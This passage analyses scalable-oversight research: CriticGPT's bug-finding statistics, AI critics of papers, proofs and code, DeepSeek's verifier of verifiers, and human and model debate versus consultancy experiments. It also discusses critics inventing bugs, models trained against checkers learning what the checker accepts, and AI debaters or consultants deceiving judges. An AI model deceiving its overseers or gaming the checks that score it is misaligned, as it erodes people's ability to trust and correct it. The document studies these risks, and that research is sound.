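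Both models caught many more planted bugs than the contractors, who were OpenAI's usual labelling workforce, and CriticGPT caught more than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poor results mainly to shorter reviews, then to a lack of specialised knowledge (for instance, of a particular Python library), and then to the difficulty of the bugs. If they are right about the order, much of the critics' advantage came from writing longer lists of objections, and contractors who had to list more problems might have closed part of the gap. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely have beaten the models, but the comparison doesn't show how the critics compare with expert programmers.

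Raters, who did not know who had written each critique, preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time when the bugs were planted. When the bugs were natural, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. A study that used only planted bugs would have made CriticGPT look considerably more useful than it was on natural ones.

### Which critiques lost to CriticGPT 63% of the time

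Published accounts use the 63% figure for two different comparisons. In the abstract of McAleese and colleagues' paper, it is the share of cases in which raters preferred a model's critique to a human's. In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the post that announced the work, it is the share in which they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's. Both are correct, because the two comparisons happened to produce almost the same number.

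| Comparison on natural bugs | Raters preferred the first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

The coincidence led to a mistaken explanation in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s CriticGPT uses generative AI to spot errors in generative AI’s outputs* (2024). The article reports that raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human contractors, and attributes this partly to CriticGPT making fewer trivial complaints and false claims. OpenAI gave that reason for the preference over ChatGPT. It cannot explain the preference over contractors, who made fewer such errors than either model. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques despite its invented bugs, presumably because it also found more real problems.

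The intervals in the table are narrower than conventional 95% intervals. A 95% interval for the comparison between CriticGPT and contractors would run from about 58% to 67%, which still excludes an even split. The difference between 62.8% and 60.4% is well within the noise. When raters compared each with a contractor's unaided work, they liked critiques from contractors using CriticGPT about as much as critiques from CriticGPT alone. The claim in Maginative's *OpenAI Unveils CriticGPT* that such teams write better reviews than either people or AI alone therefore needs support from some other measure.

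### Why teams of people and critics invented fewer bugs

One such measure is the number of invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues formed their teams by filling in the contractor's form with CriticGPT's critique before the contractor started. The contractor could keep, delete or edit each comment and add new ones. Contractors often kept or deleted comments, and less often edited or added them.

Contractors working alone had the lowest rate of invented bugs and trivial complaints, followed by the teams, CriticGPT and then ChatGPT. In the teams, contractors mainly filtered CriticGPT's suggestions and added few of their own. This pattern of edits suggests why the teams had a lower rate than CriticGPT alone, since deleting a false comment lowers the rate of invented bugs.

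Contractors did not delete every false suggestion, so the teams invented more bugs than contractors working alone. OpenAI acknowledges that people sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a bug that the model invented. In one of McAleese and colleagues' samples, CriticGPT reviewed a short encryption program and warned of a clash between two software libraries and of a skipped integrity check. The researchers note that at least one of its comments is wrong, but a contractor without experience of cryptography could easily have found them all plausible and kept them.

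The teams' critiques were much more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, but no more so than CriticGPT's. On this basis, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a paper on combining human and AI judgement, says that CriticGPT could not help the team exceed the AI's own performance. This is fair for comprehensiveness but leaves out precision. The teams could be as comprehensive as CriticGPT while inventing fewer bugs, and McAleese and colleagues found that no search setting gave CriticGPT alone an equally good combination of the two. A shorter list with the same real bugs is useful to an overseer with limited time.

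The rates of invented bugs are less certain than the rates of bugs caught. Raters usually agreed about whether a critique mentioned a specified bug, since they had its description, but they agreed less often about the critique's other qualities, such as whether it contained trivial complaints. Judging an objection can also take more skill than the raters had. In a later talk, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, CriticGPT researcher Trębacz recalled dismissing several comments from a newer code-review model and discovering only after an hour's work that they were right. Some of the bugs that raters classed as invented may therefore have been real.

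### Errors in answers that a person had called flawless

Neither test set contains natural errors that people had missed. McAleese and colleagues came closest to testing CriticGPT on such errors when they ran it, without the search, on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had marked "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code, so they were also unlike the tasks CriticGPT was trained on. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with access to the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating 6% of the time.

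The 24% and 6% figures don't show that critiques make people four times as likely to find a missed error, or even that reviewers with critiques find more errors overall. The 24% refers only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while McAleese and colleagues describe no such selection for the 6%. They also don't report how many answers the critic flagged. Suppose that there are 1,000 "flawless" answers and that unaided reviewers would downgrade 60 of them. If reviewers with critiques downgrade 24% of the flagged answers, they downgrade 24 when the critic flags 100, 60 when it flags 250, and 120 when it flags 500.

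CriticGPT might still save effort by helping reviewers choose which answers to reread. In the example with 250 flagged answers, reviewers find 60 errors by rereading a quarter of the data. McAleese and colleagues also found that they were more likely to find a problem, and saw fewer invented ones, when they started with the answers whose critiques the reward model scored highest.

The groups also differ in that only one set of reviewers read critiques. A critique can point out an error that the reviewer would have missed, or it can persuade the reviewer to downgrade a good answer. The 24% includes both kinds of downgrade. To separate the effect of reading a critique from the effect of choosing suspicious answers, researchers could take only flagged answers and show the critique to a random half of the reviewers. Someone would still have to check which downgrades were correct.

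SiliconANGLE overstated the result when it reported that CriticGPT found errors in 24% of the "flawless" data. The figure covers only the cases that CriticGPT flagged. Most of its flags did not lead to a substantial downgrade, though some of these may have been correct but minor objections. Counting only objections that identify a serious problem, CriticGPT's precision on this data was at most about a quarter. Low precision is expected here because serious problems should be rare in work that a person has already approved.

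### Bugs found and decisions improved

McAleese and colleagues directly tested whether critiques improve people's decisions, but only on difficult problems from programming competitions. They gave contractors two solutions to the same problem, one that passed the automated tests and one that failed, and asked which was correct. Contractors had 20 minutes and could not run the code. Some also saw a critique of each solution.

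The critiques made no significant difference in the programming experiment, much as Saunders and colleagues had found with summaries. The critic was an early version that wrote a single critique without the search, so the result may not apply to the final CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues suggest the critiques didn't help because obtaining correct solutions to problems this hard took a large number of attempts from ChatGPT, while the critic had one attempt at finding the bug. This would worry an overseer, because a critic may need a comparable amount of computation to keep up with a system that searches for its answers. They did not study in depth what happens when the critic gets more computation.

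The contractors had trouble telling working programs from broken ones, so nobody could rely on them to delete a critic's false comments. Invented bugs would do the most damage on tasks where reviewers have this trouble.

McAleese and colleagues list several other limits. The code was short. Answers in the training data averaged fewer than 400 tokens (pieces of words), about a page, and no program was spread over several files. Each error could be described by quoting one place in the code, whereas a serious bug in a large program can arise from how distant parts interact. CriticGPT gave its critique only once, so the contractor couldn't ask what it meant and another model couldn't reply. Training reduced the rate of invented bugs and trivial complaints, but McAleese and colleagues describe the remaining rate as "still quite high".

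McAleese and colleagues also assumed, without testing it, that better critiques would lead to a better ChatGPT. The full test would train one model on ratings from people with a critic and another on ratings from people without one, then compare their code. They considered this too expensive, and gave a reason the assumption might fail. Human mistakes that differ from rater to rater partly cancel out over thousands of ratings. If all the raters use the same critic, its mistakes will push their ratings in the same direction, and a model trained on those ratings can learn to write code that is rated highly because of the critic's mistakes.

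### Critics in labelling pipelines

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024, it said it was beginning to integrate similar models into the process people use to rate ChatGPT's answers. More than two years later, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that there is no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols in production.

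These statements are compatible because OpenAI announced only the start of an integration. CriticGPT itself does not seem to have lasted. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a post introducing OpenAI's newer code reviewer, that CriticGPT had influenced their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The newer reviewer automatically examines every code change that OpenAI's programmers propose internally. Trębacz presented it as a case of scalable oversight in practice.

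Whether Bodkin and colleagues are right therefore depends on what counts as a protocol. A model that criticises code for the person who must approve it does what McAleese and colleagues designed CriticGPT to do, and OpenAI has documented using such a model in production. The claim is easier to defend if it refers to structured procedures such as debate, or to critics that assist the people whose ratings train a model.

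OpenAI uses automated checks when it trains models to write code. Trębacz and colleagues explain that these checks favour recall and can tolerate false alarms, while the reviewer that programmers see favours precision because people ignore a tool that is often wrong. The training checks score the model's work automatically, without the human reviewers who reduced the number of invented bugs in the CriticGPT experiments. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy its checker may learn overly cautious or stylised habits. They do not compare models trained on human ratings made with and without a critic's help, so their work does not test the assumption behind CriticGPT either.

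## Critics of proofs, research papers and large codebases

The programs that CriticGPT reviewed were about a page long. Research papers, long proofs and large codebases are closer in size to a detailed plan. They also contain documented natural flaws, since authors correct and withdraw papers. Some researchers have tested critics on such work by counting how many known errors they find, while others have run them on ordinary papers and had people check what they report.

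### Errors that authors and referees documented

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built SPOT, a test of whether models can find errors in research papers. They searched papers withdrawn from the preprint archive arXiv and comments on PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published research. They kept an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it and a reader could find it in the paper itself. This left 91 errors in 83 papers from ten fields; 59 of the errors led to corrections and 32 to retractions. Each model received a whole paper with its figures and had to list every error and its location.

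OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of the errors on average and 37.8% at least once in four attempts. Its precision was 6.1%, but Son and colleagues counted an objection as correct only if it matched an acknowledged error, so a real error that nobody had reported would count as a false alarm. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes that this figure is therefore not the share of objections that are true. That share may still have been low. Experts examined the objections of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to a few withdrawn papers in mathematics and materials science, and found only one genuine error that had not already been acknowledged, a wrong unit of surface area. One of the mathematics papers had a gap in its central argument that invalidated most of its results, but both models objected only to Section 3, the one part that the gap did not affect.

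Those models date from the spring of 2025. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler et al., 2026) repeated part of the test with a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. The model found 16 of them (55.2%) in a single reading. Google's tool found 26 (89.7%) with the same model. The tool divides a paper into segments, spends more computation on the difficult ones and merges the reports.

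Jayaram and colleagues list o3's 21.1% beside these scores, which overstates the newer model's advance. The 21.1% covers all of SPOT, including 27 duplicated or manipulated images, none of which o3 found. o3 had already found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs within four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more lenient grader, as they acknowledge. The gain from 55.2% to 89.7% is better evidence, because both scores used the same errors and grader. But the grader checked only whether a report contained the known error, so the result doesn't show how many false objections the reports also contained.

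Repeated readings tend to add false objections. In an example from Jayaram and colleagues, a model raises ten issues per reading and has a 10% chance of finding the critical error. After ten readings, someone must sift through about 100 issues to find one that matters. Their tool removes duplicates and checks some claims by web search. When authors tried an earlier version before submitting to two computer science conferences, 56% of respondents at one and 65% at the other considered its feedback mostly or entirely factual. Among respondents, 12% at the first conference and 35% at the second said it had found theoretical errors that took more than an hour to fix. These authors chose to answer a survey, so they may not be typical.

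In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) assembled a larger set of natural errors from 100 mathematics papers whose authors later corrected a particular lemma or theorem. GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40% of the 109 known errors even after eight runs. It only had to name the right location, so it could get credit for objecting to the right lemma for the wrong reason.

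Their second test used proofs from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians refereed AI-written proofs of research-level problems. An objection counted as correct only if it matched one of the referees' objections. Because the referees had reviewed every proof in full, Barkallah and colleagues treated any other objection as false, which let them measure precision as well as recall. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the referees' errors with 76% precision when it checked the proofs as written. When it first rewrote each proof as short modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and checked them separately, it found 66% with 77% precision. The test contains only 24 errors, so the difference in recall is about three errors. Barkallah and colleagues also kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, which probably removed some of the flaws that are hardest to judge.

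### Errors that people confirmed after a critic reported them

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a critic built on GPT-5 over 2,500 published AI papers. It looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, and reported at least one in 99.2% of the papers. The researchers then checked all 316 mistakes it had reported in 60 papers where it had flagged a potentially serious one. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%, and considered 86 of these potentially serious.

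A critic that objects to nearly every paper is little help in deciding which to reject. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three open models claimed to find "clear errors" in most published articles. A spot check found that some of these claims were wrong and others were correct but trivial. An overseer who uses such a critic on plans will need to judge how serious each objection is.

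Checking only the reported errors leaves the critic's recall unknown. Bianchi and colleagues read 316 error reports on 60 papers and confirmed 263. The critic's recall would be 88% if those papers contained 300 real mistakes, but 44% if they contained 600. To get some estimate of recall, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers that members of the team had written. The critic found 60% of those, which doesn't establish what share of natural mistakes it would find.

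The reports that Bianchi and colleagues checked also came from their own tool. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI models. The scientists judged 86% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, 84% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 82% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's. The figure was 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst. Two scientists who rated the same criticism agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

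About a quarter of the models' criticisms appeared in no human review, and 82% of these were correct. This is direct evidence that critics find natural flaws that expert reviewers miss. The test of CriticGPT on natural bugs could not provide such evidence. The scientists rated the additional criticisms highly significant somewhat less often than those a human had also raised.

Kim and colleagues then automated the ratings to test newer models. They counted a criticism towards precision only if it was correct, significant and well supported, and they measured recall against human criticisms that met the same standard. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 27% to 42%, with no loss of precision, when the limit on criticisms was raised from five to fifteen, so the lower limit explained part of its low recall. But human reviews don't list all of a paper's flaws, since one reviewer typically raises only about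 a quarter of the points that another does.

| Test | Critic | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues: errors that authors acknowledged | o3 | 21.1% | At least 6.1% |
| Jayaram and colleagues: 29 of those errors, in equations and proofs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2% | Not measured |
| The same 29 errors | Google's tool | 89.7% | Not measured |
| Barkallah and colleagues: errors that referees found in AI-written proofs | GPT-5.5, checking separate modules | 66% | 77% |
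| Bianchi and colleagues: mistakes in published AI papers | GPT-5 with a second check | 60.0% (planted only) | 83.2% |
| Kim and colleagues: human reviewers' best criticisms | Claude Opus 4.7, up to five criticisms | 39.0% | 71.5% |
| The same criticisms | GPT-5.4, up to fifteen criticisms | 42.3% | 95.5% |

### Checking the critic with a second model

A critic can reject a flawed proof for an invented reason. The Chinese company DeepSeek met this problem when it trained a critic of competition proofs for *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Mathematicians first scored model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The critic read each proof, listed its issues and predicted the score. If the mathematicians' score was $s$ and the critic's was $s'$, the critic received the reward

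$$1 - |s' - s|.$$

Suppose a proof has a fatal gap in step 7. A critic that scores the proof 0 but reports a nonexistent error in step 3 still receives the full reward of 1, because the reward doesn't depend on the list of issues.

DeepSeek therefore had mathematicians grade the critic's analyses too. They judged whether the reported issues existed and whether they justified the score. A second model learned to give these grades, and DeepSeek resumed training the critic with its reward multiplied by the second model's grade $m$:

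$$(1 - |s' - s|) \times m.$$

If the second model recognises that step 3 is fine and gives the analysis a grade of 0, the critic now receives nothing.

On proofs held out of training, the average grade of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. The change seems to have improved the critic's reasons but not its verdicts. However, the second model produced both the training reward and these final grades, so the critic may partly have learned what that model accepts. Bianchi and colleagues' critic also has a second stage that removes false reports. Their 83.2% is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much that stage contributes.

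DeepSeek then used the two models to label new proofs without people. The critic writes several analyses of each proof, and the second model checks each reported issue several times. An analysis counts as valid if most of those checks confirm it. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score. If the checks confirm none of the reported issues, the proof receives a 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining cases or sends them to experts. This procedure entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and DeepSeek reports that the labels agreed well with expert judgement.

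The second model only examines flaws that the critic reports, so DeepSeek relies on repeated attempts to catch flaws that the critic misses. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, 64 attempts will find it at least once with probability $1 - 0.9^{64}$, or about 99.9%. If every attempt overlooks the flaw for the same reason, more attempts don't help. The proof then receives a 1, and the next version of the critic learns to accept it. The First Proof results suggest this is a real concern, because additional runs hardly increased GPT-5.5's recall when it checked the proofs as written.

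### Code reviewers in daily use

AI code review provides evidence from a much larger amount of ordinary work. Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments from OpenAI's automated reviewer. The rate was 53% for comments on code written by people and 46% for comments on changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

A code change doesn't prove that the comment was about a real bug. The programmer may have accepted a suggestion about style, or added an unnecessary safety check because that was quicker than working out whether it was needed. Codex often helped make the changes, so acting on a mistaken comment took less effort. Ignored comments may also be correct, like the ones Trębacz dismissed and later found to be right. A stronger test would be to run the program before and after the change on an input that should trigger the reported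 bug.

The 52.7% also leaves out bugs that the reviewer missed. It commented on 36% of the changes that Codex had written, and this rate doesn't measure errors in the other 64%. OpenAI did measure recall on a set of known bugs, but the set included only bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, so it excludes any that the earlier reviewer overlooked. The reviewer found more of the known bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the reviewer and the coding agent are the same underlying model, so the reviewer might come to miss the agent's errors. They report that fewer approved changes later needed a bug fix, which is closer to what an overseer wants to know, but they give no figures.

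Independent researchers have studied how developers in public repositories respond to AI code review. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) compares the effects of AI and human comments across 16 review tools on GitHub. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) examines responses to 54,713 comments from three coding agents in 341 repositories. Response rates don't show whether the comments were right, which has to be checked separately.

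When one AI agent edits code because another criticised it, the edit shows only that the two models agreed, so it is weaker evidence of a real flaw than an edit a person chose to make. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined changes that AI agents had proposed to popular repositories. About 61% had no recorded review, although maintainers may have read some of them without commenting. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest.

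### Which flaws critics catch and miss

Critics have done well on mistakes they can check against a formula or calculation in the text. Bianchi and colleagues' critic found 67% of the planted mathematical mistakes and 54% of the wrong cross-references, but the test had only 90 planted mistakes across four categories, so this difference could be due to chance. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study most often praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and methods. They also valued that the AI reviewers read the submitted source code, which human reviewers rarely have time to do.

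A critic can miss a flaw even when the flaw can be checked against the text. In *ProReviewer* (2026), a small model trained to review papers found only 27% of the errors planted in findings, results and conclusions. Many of the errors it missed were inconsistent numbers. It also recorded some errors in its working notes but left them out of the final review, which resembles the detection-critique gap.

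Flaws spread over a long text seem harder to find. One of the SPOT papers gave the best concentration of an acid as 0.006–0.016 M, but its experiments used 0.2 M. o3 reported a contradiction, but the first figure was for the final mixture and the second for the acid before mixing, and the paper did not show the calculation that connects them. Barkallah and colleagues' modules help with this kind of problem. In one competition proof, an early result established that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The module for the lemma placed the two statements side by side, and the model caught the error. The modules also raised the same model's recall on research proofs, so some misses probably come from the length of the text rather than missing knowledge.

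Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues in code and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run the program than when it saw only the proposed change.

AI critics struggle when they need specialised outside knowledge. The scientists' most common complaint about the AI reviewers was that the reviewers did not know what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2, for example, criticised a particle physics paper for not giving enough detail to reproduce its analysis, but physicists at CERN normally keep such details internal. Critics can use better-known facts. Bianchi and colleagues' critic, which had no web access, noticed that a paper had overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold.

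Retrieving papers helps AI reviewers find citation errors in some fields. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on planted errors. The only system required to retrieve papers found 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system found more than 27%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, perhaps because the other models' training had already covered that literature.

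The models' clearest weakness is in noticing omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models had found nearly all the errors in his first set, so he made the test harder by deleting important information as well as inserting mistakes. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors. All the systems together found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. For instance, Litvak removed one paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that some might be unreported. The test used only planted errors, and Litvak did not measure false alarms, although GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find its 71 errors.

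The forgotten passport in the Bali example is an omission of this kind, since every sentence in the travel plan can be true. Asking critics to look harder for omissions might also produce more false alarms. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study complained in 37 comments that an AI reviewer had called something missing when the paper contained it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias in climate models, but the paper described a correction and gave its equation. To check such an objection, an overseer may have to search the whole document, which is much more work than checking one faulty line.

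## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

An overseer who can't search a whole document depends on someone else to point to the passage that matters. Most early debate experiments set up this situation. Two debaters read a long story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge, who can read little or none of the story, picks one of the answers.

The stories and questions come from QuALITY, a reading test that Bowman and colleagues also used. People wrote the questions after reading the whole story (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). Readers under tight time limits could answer only half of them, so skimming is usually not enough. Each question has four possible answers, and debate researchers keep the right one and the wrong one that readers found most tempting. They mostly use old science fiction stories, because a judge can't guess their plots from general knowledge.

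*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a story about an alien ship that has captured some humans. The question is what the ship is mainly concerned about. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer who defended the wrong answer quoted the ship's machine telling the passengers that its masters will be displeased if they arrive damaged, then argued that anyone who wants captives unharmed is probably a bounty hunter. The quotation is genuine, but the story never mentions bounty hunters.

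### What a verified quotation proves

A debater could invent a plot in which the wrong answer is right, and a judge without the story couldn't tell. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, guarded against this by having debaters put their quotations between tags. A program then searched the story for the same words, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and marked each quotation as verified or unverified. Judges were told to trust only verified quotations, but model judges sometimes accepted unverified ones anyway.

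A verified quotation proves only that the words appear in the story. The debater may still have misread them, and a later passage may contradict them. Excerpts also can't prove that something is missing, so the judge in the example can't confirm that there are no bounty hunters. But a debater who claims there are none can challenge the opponent to quote a passage that mentions them, and the opponent's failure to do so is good evidence for the claim. Khan and colleagues told their debaters to point out when an opponent had offered no quotation.

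### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

The earliest of these studies gave each side a single turn. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the story. The judges, 194 crowd workers, had 90 seconds per question and could look through the story during that time. They worked in three conditions: with the story alone, with the story and the excerpts, and with the story, the excerpts and the arguments.

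About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts, and 71.7% with the excerpts and arguments. The order was the same on the remaining questions. The excerpts helped, but adding arguments to them did not. In a later survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had distrusted and ignored the arguments, some from the start and others after being misled.

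The writers had not responded to each other, so a misleading argument went unanswered. In the two-turn follow-up, Parrish and colleagues added a counter-argument to each argument. They also kept only the best 16 of 32 judges and allowed five minutes per judgement. These judges were right 72.2% of the time with the arguments and counter-arguments, and 74.8% with only the excerpts. When the researchers changed the scoring so that judges should abstain unless at least 75% sure, the figures were 64.7% and 66.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Poor writing is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement, since annotators who checked a sample against the stories rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

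### Human debaters and human judges

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues obtained a positive result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges saw only the debaters' statements and the quotations in them, not the full story. The 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team.

Both debaters wrote opening statements at the same time and then took turns. After each round, the judge could ask questions and gave a probability for each answer. The judge also decided when to stop. A judge who had continued $t$ times and ended with probability $p$ on the right answer received the score

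$$\log_2 p - 0.05t.$$

A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. One who continues twice and reaches 90% scores about −0.25. The formula rewards judges for reporting their real confidence and for stopping when they would learn little from another round.

For comparison, participants also judged consultancies, in which the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time and could write twice as much per round as each debater. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. The average score in consultancies was −1.24, so judges would have scored better by reporting 50% confidence and stopping immediately.

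The difference in accuracy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers began running consultancies about four months after the debates, and the group of participants changed in between. The difference was still significant after adjusting for differences between judges, but barely (p = 0.049).

Michael and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a debater and consultant, again with human judges, and found no advantage for debate. Accuracy was 78% in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 often wasted its turns in debates by repeating earlier quotations, which made up 35% of the text it quoted, compared with 3% for people. It was also poor at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one.

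### Model debaters with human and model judges

Khan and colleagues had more success with model debaters. In their main test, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds, writing simultaneously in each. Transcripts were limited to 900 words in both debate and consultancy, so debate did not give the judge more to read. Twenty-one human judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions, with no feedback on whether they were right.

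Human judges were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies, while model judges were right 76% and 54% of the time. Without any transcript, humans scored 60% and models 48%, though the 60% comes from a separate set of 24 questions and is only a rough comparison. A model judge that could read the story reached 92.5%, so debate closed about three-fifths of the gap between that score and the 48% models scored without a transcript.

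Human judges could also tell fairly well when to trust their own verdicts. When the researchers kept only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence after reading a finished debate, 65% of the questions remained, and 94% of the verdicts on them were right. An overseer could use such a threshold to decide which cases need more work. Model judges' confidence was much less useful because they were consistently overconfident.

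### How more persuasive debaters affected accuracy

Better debaters may not help the judge, because they also defend wrong answers more skilfully. Khan and colleagues tested this by making debaters more persuasive without retraining them. In their main method, the debater wrote several versions of its argument, up to 16 in the main test. A second model, which couldn't see the story, then picked the version most likely to convince a judge of the debater's answer.

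They measured persuasiveness by how often a debater won, whether or not it was right. Debaters argued each question twice and swapped sides, because some answers are easier to defend. A tournament among 20 debaters then gave each one an Elo rating, as in chess. For debaters with ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the expected share of wins for the first is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}.$$

When each model chose from 16 arguments, GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo had −60. With this 201-point difference, GPT-4-Turbo should win about 76% of their debates. The calculation uses only the judge's choices, so researchers could do it for questions nobody knows the answer to.

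Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions, and checked the judge's decisions against the answer key. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Since both copies were equally skilled, the extra skill must have helped the side with the right answer more. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as consultants won more often.

The debate result is encouraging, but part of the trend comes from comparing stronger models with weaker ones. The underlying model affected persuasiveness more than the selection of arguments did, and selection worked less well when the model picking the arguments differed from the judge. With human judges, two weaker debaters rated 79 and −60 led to similar accuracy, although model judges had found one much more persuasive than the other. People and models therefore seem to be persuaded by different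 things. The debaters were also models trained to be honest, and they sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. A model more practised at deception might benefit more from selecting its most persuasive lies.

### Why the later studies found a benefit

| Debaters | Judges | Judge's access to the story | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in comparison conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
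| Writers, one turn | Crowd workers | 90 seconds | 71.7% (half of the questions) | 73.3% with excerpts only |
| Writers, two turns | Selected freelancers | 5 minutes | 72.2% | 74.8% with excerpts only |
| People, mostly trained debaters | People | None | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| GPT-4 | People | None | 78% | 80% with consultancy |
| GPT-4-Turbo | People | None | 88% | 78% with consultancy, 60% with no transcript |
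| GPT-4-Turbo | Models | None | 76% | 54% with consultancy, 48% with no transcript |

Michael and colleagues suggested three reasons why their result differed from that of Parrish and colleagues. Their own debates had no fixed length, so a debater always had to expect a reply. The judges could ask questions. They also couldn't read the story, so they had to rely on the debaters.

Khan and colleagues' results give little support to the explanations based on length and questions. People who read a finished debate were as accurate as people who questioned the debaters along the way, and model judges did best after one or two rounds. Length or questions may still matter for debaters who argue as Michael and colleagues' did, but a debate can evidently help without being long or letting the judge ask questions.

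Debater skill is a better-supported explanation. Human judges did worse with Khan and colleagues' weaker models than with GPT-4-Turbo, and Michael and colleagues' judges did better with human debaters than with GPT-4. But Parrish and colleagues' writers were also experienced, and skill can't fully explain GPT-4's poor results, because judges in an early round of Khan and colleagues' study reached at least 86% accuracy with the same version of GPT-4 and no selection of arguments. Differences in the prompts or questions may have contributed.

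The later studies also changed the comparison, testing whether a judge does better with two opposing advocates than with one. Parrish and colleagues had tested whether arguments help a judge who already has excerpts chosen by both sides. The two comparisons can give different results even if the debates are equally good.

Khan and colleagues ran one test closer to Parrish and colleagues' question. A GPT-4-Turbo judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote the story, less accurate when they could also argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. The arguments made it easier for a debater with the wrong answer to mislead the judge. This fits the earlier null results, in which excerpts helped and arguments added nothing. The test used only one model judge, and people may need some explanation to see why a quotation matters. But 13 of the 16 human judges who answered a survey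 said they mostly relied on the quotations.

### Whether consultancy is too easy to beat

The advantage of debate over consultancy also depends on how often the consultant is wrong. Suppose that a judge is right 90% of the time when the consultant defends the right answer and 60% when the consultant defends the wrong one. If the researcher assigns each answer half of the time, the judge's accuracy is 75%. If the consultant chooses its own answer and picks the right one 95% of the time, accuracy becomes

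$$0.95 \times 90\% + 0.05 \times 60\% = 88.5\%.$$

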